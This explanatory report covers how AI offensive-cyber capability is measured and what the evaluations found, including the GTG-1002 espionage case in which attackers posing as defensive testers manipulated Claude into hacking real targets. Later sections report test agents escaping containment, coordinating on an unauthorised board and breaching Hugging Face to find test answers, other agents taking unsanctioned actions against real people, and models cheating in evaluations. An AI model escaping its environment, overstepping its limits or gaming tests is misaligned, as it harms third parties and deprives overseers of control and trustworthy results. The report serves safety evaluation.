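Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the slope, which sets how much success falls each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the human time at which p is one half. The horizon for any other success rate q is the 50% horizon halved ln(q / (1 − q)) / β times.

For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8 / 0.2) is about 1.39. Dividing by a slope of 0.7 gives almost exactly two halvings, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour. A slope of 0.35 gives about four halvings, which reduces the 80% horizon to about 15 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability. The measure ignores how long the model takes, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for four hours.

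The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Cyber tasks may or may not follow the same pattern.

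Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied the method to cyberattack tasks with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm estimated the 50% horizon of two leading models at about three hours of human work, with a budget of two million tokens. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens on its harder puzzles, so the three-hour estimate is for a fairly tight budget.

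Any horizon is only as good as its human times, and researchers get these in very different ways.

| Test | Tasks | Human time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes | The first team to solve each puzzle in competition, as recorded by Zhang and colleagues |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | About 5 hours | An earlier study of experts reproducing known flaws, cited by Wang and colleagues |
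| CVE-Bench | 40 | No attacker baseline | Zhu and colleagues give 5 to 24 person-hours per flaw, but for building the task |
| "The Last Ones" | 1 range of 32 steps | 20 hours | An estimate by AISI |
| METR's software tasks | 228 | A separate time for each task | An average of successful timed attempts, or an expert's value for 29 per cent of tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian |

The fastest team in a competition is quicker than a typical professional working alone. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied heavily on Cybench's times for an early estimate of cyber horizons. Peters later agreed with a reader that these times are not very comparable with other human times, and that this could help explain why his horizons were so much lower than METR's for software. The CyberGym figure is probably also too low, because the standard task doesn't include a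 working example of the flaw, and the experts needed much longer without one.

### Budgets, tools and refusals

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied how scores change with the number of tokens a model may use. On AISI's set of 71 CTF puzzles, all ten models compared were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million. A score at one budget may therefore reflect the token limit rather than the most the model can do. Scores at low budgets are still worth reporting because they show what an attacker with little money could do.

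Time limits have the same effect, and they affect some models more than others. ExploitGym allowed two hours per task. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos kept finding solutions well past two hours. The two-hour limit therefore understated the gap between the two models.

Feedback on attempts also raises scores. In AISI's cyber tests, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task, so it could keep trying after a failure. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback using Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge outside security. Repeated submissions raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it was not.

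The choice of tools can matter as much as the choice of model. On CVE-Bench, the agent design from Cybench succeeded on 2.5 per cent of tasks with five attempts and a description of the flaw, while teams of agents with specialised security software reached 13 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues found that web search and a fuller command line improved the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worsened those of GPT-4o. A model's settings also matter. GPT-5's score on CyberGym rose from 7.7 to 22 per cent when Wang and colleagues turned on its "thinking" mode.

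Safeguards can hide a capability completely. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 120 ExploitGym tasks after OpenAI disabled its safety filters for the research. With the default filters on, it succeeded on none, and in 88 per cent of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tool. Disabling the filters did not remove refusals learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 tasks. Some refusals are hard to spot. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes "soft refusals", in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b offered general advice on a puzzle without trying to solve it.

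Testers should decide whether to remove safeguards based on the threat model. They should keep the filters on to assess the risk from a criminal with an ordinary customer account, but remove all safeguards and get the highest score they can to assess the risk from a thief who has the weights.

### Leaked answers and faulty graders

A model may do well on an evaluation because it saw the answers in training. Solutions to competition puzzles and details of old flaws are published online and can end up in training data. Cybench's designers guarded against this by choosing recent puzzles, nearly half of them newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested. That protection was lost as models with more recent training data came out. *Ulysses* (2026) describes WebExploitGym, a set of 25 web flaws that all became public after the tested models' training data ended. Its designers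 will also have to keep replacing the flaws as newer models come out.

Answers can also leak during a test. An agent with internet access may look up a published solution. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress another model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. Testers have to restore the target to a clean state before each run to prevent this.

Grading can also be wrong. In CyberGym, an input passes if it crashes the old program but not the repaired one. If the repaired version also fixed some other flaw, an input that triggers that flaw instead will pass. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examines a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3 per cent of tasks. The score fell to 78.8 per cent when Ding and Wu required evidence that each input had triggered the intended flaw.

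Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 338 of the 1,507 tasks, such as a description that matched a different flaw from the one in the crash report. Some of these faults lower scores. In 217 tasks, the repaired version appeared to keep at least part of the intended flaw, so a correct input could crash both versions and be marked as a failure. They relied partly on language models for these judgements and say that the verdicts on individual inputs still need independent checking.

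ExploitGym addresses the same problem by using AI judges to read the record of each attempt that captured a flag. Mythos captured 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes, because in the other 69 cases it did not use the flaw it had been given. GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. The judges were fairly accurate. On 58 attempts that people had also labelled, one judge agreed with the human label every time and the other, a Claude model, agreed 56 times. In both of its errors, Claude credited an attempt that used the wrong flaw. Claude was the only judge of the Mythos runs, so any remaining error may favour Mythos slightly.

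Whether the stricter count is better depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding how urgently to repair a particular flaw needs to know whether a model can exploit that flaw. An attacker can use any flaw that works, so the 226 flags may be the more relevant number for estimating what an attacker could do.

Fixing a benchmark's grader can make results from different versions incomparable. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that version 2.0 of CVE-Bench corrected faults in the original design, and that version 2.1.0 replaced one of the outcomes that count as success. A result on the first version therefore can't be compared with one on the latest, although both versions have the same name.

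### What a report should disclose

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of computing budgets and comparing successive models at the same budgets. For readers to interpret a cyber score, the report should also state:

- which version of the model and the benchmark the testers used, and which tasks they left out;
- what the agent knew about the flaw, what tools and instructions it had, and whether the target's defences were on;
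- the limits on tokens and time for each attempt;
- how many attempts and submissions the agent had, whether it learned which ones were correct, and how the testers combined the results;
- whether safety filters were active, and how many failures were refusals;
- when the answers became public, and whether the agent could search the internet;
- how often people checked the grader's decisions, including its rejections;
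- who supplied the human times, and whether they measured or estimated them.

Evaluators should test every model in a comparison under the same conditions, or report where the conditions differ. In ExploitGym, for instance, Mythos received a file of instructions that the other models did not, which makes its lead over GPT-5.5 harder to interpret.

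## What have cyber evaluations found?

In 2023 the strongest AI models failed more than nine in ten attempts at AISI's apprentice-level security tasks. By December 2026 two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network that specialists had hardened against attack. Evaluators know less about how such models would perform against people defending a network. Much of the evidence on flaws in real software comes from companies that build or test the models.

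### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI grades its short tasks by the cybersecurity experience a person would need. Apprentice-level tasks require one to three years, and expert-level tasks require ten or more. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens for each.

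Progress on simulated networks came later. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's first two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the token budget produced roughly the same gain in performance, and the researchers saw no plateau.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". In April, Mythos averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

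The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower", where the earlier version got stuck, is better evidence.

By July, models were close to the maximum score on "The Last Ones". In a joint assessment by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The same month, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so completing a task does not always demonstrate the skill it was meant to test.

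### A hardened network

AISI responded with harder ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the most difficult, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the network have separate account systems. Other protections include a dedicated machine for administrators and software that monitors each computer for malicious activity. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy contains no deliberate route to the goal.

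The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

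The table sets these runs beside AISI's earlier ones.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal | Budget, or median use per run | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
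| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | Not stated |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not stated | Off |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours, $429 | Off |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run | 15.4 hours, $168, 73.1 million tokens | Off |

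The Jakarta Post reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That may be its fastest run, since the 15.4 hours reported by Help Net Security is a median.

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real hardened network. Nobody was watching for the attack or responding to it. AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they worked badly inside the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, so the runs are poor evidence of whether the models could break in from outside. But AISI thinks that better tools, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling".

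Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

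Other tests help show where GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 85 to 100 per cent on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks. Average success at evasion, or avoiding detection, rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. An attacker would need that skill against a staffed security team, which Zero Energy did not have.

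SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a second-hand account of OpenAI's tests, reports that Astra scored 88.0 per cent on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four, while Sol scored 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. If Sol had had a 55.9 per cent chance of solving each task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to about 96 per cent. Its actual score was much lower, which suggests that it kept failing the same tasks, most of which Astra can now do.

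None of these figures measures uplift, and AISI did not test it for the Astra models. RAND's trial with people found mostly small effects, but it ended in January 2026, too early to be evidence about Astra. Astra's unaided successes on Zero Energy do not measure uplift either, because a novice might misdirect the model and an expert might get more out of it.

### How fast are the models improving?

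AISI has too few ranges to fit a trend, so it estimates the pace of progress from the 80% time horizon on its short tasks. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was estimated to double every eight months. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

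Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. At the faster rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 23 months (nearly five doublings). Mythos arrived roughly six months after Sonnet 4.5 and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last once AISI lifted the token limit. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time.

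AISI still would not call the faster results a new trend, because two models could be an isolated jump and its tasks had become too easy to tell. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the tests show that its time horizon is long but not how long, and AISI's error bars for both models stretch far upwards. The completion times for the long tasks are also the least certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and estimated the rest, and it has only a few human times for the six longest tasks.

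The 4.7-month figure for earlier models is more robust, since leaving out any one model only moves it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks, or 4.0 with Mythos included. Because METR's tasks are different, the agreement gives the estimate some support, although both series follow the progress of the same few developers.

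AISI holds the token limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare old models with new ones, but recent models gain more from extra tokens, so the limit understates their abilities more. AISI has since reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. The published doubling times therefore describe progress under a low token limit, and they may understate progress for an attacker who can afford more tokens.

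In December AISI wrote that it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. It based this on how quickly models had solved one range after another since April, which is good evidence that capability has grown. But a doubling time can't be estimated from a handful of ranges that a model either solves or doesn't.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can recall published weights, so defenders want to know how long after a new ability appears in a closed model it will appear in one that anybody can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

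AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI chose the same closed models for comparison when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 of its tasks.

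The gap was wider on "The Last Ones", a cyber range where each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the frontier when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag in carrying out a long attack was more than seven months. The headline estimate of the lag fits GLM-5.2 better. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

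Safeguards hardly affected these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI overcame this by asking again. AISI made no special effort to maximise either model's performance, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed within weeks. In its joint assessment with AISI, CAISI reported that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished it in 1 of 10 attempts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI and AISI had disabled the system-level safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

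How far behind Kimi K3 was depends on the measure. It averaged close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Its single complete run came three months after Mythos first finished the range. But on *ExploitBench*, which here consisted of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, it never produced an attack that could run whatever code the attacker chose. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A model can thus complete one lucky run through a weak network and still be far behind in the most difficult exploit work.

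AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had caught up only with models released before that jump. Haigh was less cautious in December, when he used a lag of four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra on cyber tasks to become available during 2027.

### Flaws in real software

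In a set task, somebody already knows the answer. A model that searches real software may find flaws that no one has noticed, but it may also report flaws that are harmless, already known or imaginary. Someone who knows the program has to check each report before it counts as a discovery, and users are safer only after the maintainers release a patch and users install it.

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April as exceptionally good at finding flaws that others had overlooked, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. This is the developer's own claim, and a count of reported flaws could not confirm it without figures for how many of them maintainers had verified and patched. AISI's results make the claim more plausible, since Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in test systems without human help. AISI also noted that defenders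 had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models.

Critics have disputed how special Mythos was. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that GPT-5.5 was generally available. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, although it needed more scaffolding from the person prompting it.

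This objection weakens the idea that restricting Mythos kept a unique ability out of circulation, though not Anthropic's claim about the model's skill. However, the comparison with GPT-5.5 used set tasks and a simulated network, so it can't settle which model finds more unknown flaws in real programs. The smaller model's success is also hard to interpret without knowing what the extra scaffolding did, since it may have done part of the search by pointing the model towards the right piece of code.

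The claims for GPT-6 Astra go further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company combined public and private benchmarks with expert-led assessments. noze quotes OpenAI's finding that, without production safeguards, Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened browsers, and could also write exploits that gained greater privileges on hardened operating systems.

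Irregular likewise found that Astra could consistently find and exploit high-impact flaws across a range of targets, and judged that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But Astra did not succeed against Irregular's fully hardened targets. The two accounts can both be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A browser with its usual defences on, Irregular's toughest targets and AISI's simulated company may all be called hardened while presenting very different obstacles.

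### AI discoveries and encryption

Some weaknesses lie in the mathematics that software relies on, and finding one can affect many products at once. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to move faster to stronger encryption because AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The NSA called these discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

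The same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a calmer joint statement. They had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Read strictly, this rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a present threat to a few systems or a broad one later. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement does not identify the affected systems, so outsiders can't check the assessment.

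Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam argued in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements concern different questions. Well-implemented encryption may be safe today, but adversaries already collect encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. Information that has to stay secret for 20 years needs encryption that will last that long, because upgrading after the encryption is broken would not protect copies already taken. This would explain the NSA's urgency even if nobody can break the affected systems now.

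Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a finding about post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased model had made progress on mathematical problems central to those methods, and Anthropic said the work should pose no immediate threat. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery and declined to name the companies involved.

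Anthropic's finding complicates the official advice, because agencies are being urged to adopt post-quantum methods just as AI models are starting to be used to look for weaknesses in them. For now, a theoretical attack that needs a powerful quantum computer is a weak reason to keep older encryption, which such a computer would also threaten. CBS News raised the more immediate concern that thieves who break into AI developers' systems might steal new, unpublished code-breaking methods the companies have discovered.

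## How well do cyber evaluations predict what happens outside the test?

A successful run on a cyber evaluation shows that a model can carry out a particular attack under particular conditions, but not how often the attack would work elsewhere or how often anyone would try it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) therefore cautions against treating capability scores as estimates of how likely a real incident is. Since late 2025, real misuse and several accidents during testing have allowed a rough comparison with test results, which suggests that at least some of the tested skill carries over to real systems.

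### Where tests are easier than real attacks

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes internal validity (whether a score reflects the skill the designers meant to measure) from external validity (whether that skill carries over to the setting they care about). A test can have one without the other. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. A model with a 74 per cent chance of success per run would succeed 12 times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably high.

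Zero Energy differs from most companies' networks. It is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services to check logins and watch for intruders. Help Net Security adds that Zero Energy had no real users and no accumulation of old systems. Some of these simplifications can make an attack harder, since a careless employee or a forgotten server is often the easiest way in.

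AISI also told the models to obtain the scrambled form of one specific administrator's password, whereas a spy who breaks into an unfamiliar company has to work out what is worth stealing and where it is.

Failure also has less serious consequences in a test than in a real attack. Testers can restore a range after a failed run, but a failed attack on a real company may alert its staff, who can then fix the weakness. A small risk of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" carried an independent 2 per cent chance of detection, the company would notice the attack nearly half the time (1 − 0.98³²), even if every step succeeded.

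### Adding defenders and real networks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks, first alone and then against AI defenders that strengthened the machines, watched for intruders and responded to them. With the most effective arrangement of defenders, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a military intelligence scenario, it went from taking over all 16 machines to taking over none.

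The defence was weaker on a simulated business network, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent. A smaller defending model detected the attacker there ten times sooner, but it did not replace the stolen passwords and it locked itself out, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

These results probably overstate how well defenders would do in practice. Sessions on the 6- and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, while a patient attacker could come back the next week. In one setup, a single defender had full control of every machine, but a real security team has to keep the business running while it secures its systems. Most of the researchers work for two security companies, Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, and CYBER RANGES supplied some of the scenarios. The frontier model they used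 as a defender was Claude Opus 4.6, so we can't tell from the experiment who would win a contest between Astra models.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents with ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. A penetration test is an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. Their agent, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten professionals, and some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a person. But AI agents reported more nonexistent weaknesses than the professionals did, and they had trouble with programs operated by clicking on a screen. A flag-based test would largely miss the false reports, because a wrong guess at a flag usually carries no penalty.

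AISI tested several models against a test copy of its own cloud system, which had the same defences and detection systems as the live version. Every model found at least one flaw worth fixing. This is good evidence that the models' skill at finding flaws carries over to real, defended software, though finding a flaw is only part of a break-in.

### Where tests miss part of the danger

Low token limits and poor tools hold scores down, as AISI's results at different budgets show. Most automated tests also leave out the human help a real attacker would provide. When the first version of Mythos got stuck in the office part of "Cooling Tower", someone with some experience might have got it moving again within minutes, and AISI would then have learned more about its skill with industrial systems.

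Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model on its own understates the risk because attackers use it with software and tools built around it. Booz Allen is a consultancy, and its report urges the United States to invest more in AI for attack, so its warning should be treated with some caution. AISI, which has no commercial interest in such investment, took a similar view of its Zero Energy results.

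Correcting a score for all this requires modeling the attack as well as the AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from an attack without AI, then uses benchmark results to estimate how much AI would change each factor in that risk, such as the chance of writing working malware. The method uses the hardest task an AI model can solve as a proxy for its overall ability, and assumes that attackers have full access to its dangerous capabilities.

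The method needs benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, and models master new ones quickly. One of its two sources was Cybench. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93 per cent of the Cybench puzzles on the first attempt. The other source was BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark measures every part of an attack, so much of the estimate depends on the modellers' judgement.

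### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days it banned the group's accounts and notified the affected organisations.

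Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The table shows how Anthropic says the work was divided, with times from its two worked examples.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations and set up the campaign |
| Exploring | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave overall direction |
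| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
| Moving further in | Collected login details and tried them on other systems | Authorised the use of the login details |
| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

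The percentage measures the amount of work without accounting for its importance. People chose whom to attack and decided when to go further. They also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operation relied mostly on common open-source tools, so Claude's main contribution was doing familiar work quickly against many targets.

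Several outsiders doubted the account. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. An academic commentary, the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, made the same criticism. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get more cooperation from the models than anyone else could.

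Anthropic's report partly answers Tentler by describing how the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. The missing traces are a more serious problem, because without them other companies can't confirm the intrusions. Even with them, outsiders couldn't check the 80 to 90 per cent estimate, which depends on Anthropic's private records of what Claude did. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, now has an entry for the campaign, but it closely follows Anthropic's description and adds little independent support.

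If Anthropic's account is broadly right, the campaign shows how a test of an unaided model can miss a danger. Seven months before any model finished "The Last Ones", a group had used Claude to break into real organisations, with people making only brief decisions. The operators didn't need Claude to break into any particular network. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance of breaking into each of 30 independent targets would get into at least one about 96 per cent of the time.

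### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym when agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI reports that the models had reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

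The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking in its datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

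The incident is strong evidence that the skills measured in cyber tests can work against a real company. Unlike a test puzzle, Hugging Face's network was not designed to be solvable, and OpenAI found that agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment. But hundreds of agents cooperated for days at OpenAI's expense, and few criminals could match those resources. The break-in is therefore little evidence of what a single agent could do on a small budget.

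The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose. OpenAI's own report traces the unauthorised communication back to May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report also shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and that agents reached other third-party systems. Outsiders therefore examined the attack more closely than the weeks in which the behaviour developed.

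Other testers had similar problems for different reasons. At Anthropic, an accident with an internet-connected test environment affected three real organisations. Tests at Irregular led to similar cases with models from Meta and Google. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers deliberately gave agents internet access to match what an attacker would have. It reports that in a small number of runs, the agents exceeded the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs.

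That count is unusual because it includes the number of runs. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, but readers can't tell how common such incidents are without also knowing how many tests went without one.

### Containing the tests

When an evaluation tests whether a model can break into a protected network, the barriers around the test environment need to be stronger than those inside it. Otherwise, a model that can pass the test may also be able to escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to solve this.

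AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the August incident. With help from the NCSC, it tightened control of internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI ran Zero Energy offline and monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test.

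These precautions make the test less realistic. A real attacker can look up documentation, download tools and ask for help, so a model that fails offline might succeed with internet access. A tester could narrow the difference by supplying offline manuals and software, but would have to guess what the model might need. For a dangerous model, a less accurate test is easier to justify than another attack on a stranger's systems.

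### Cheating and recognising a test

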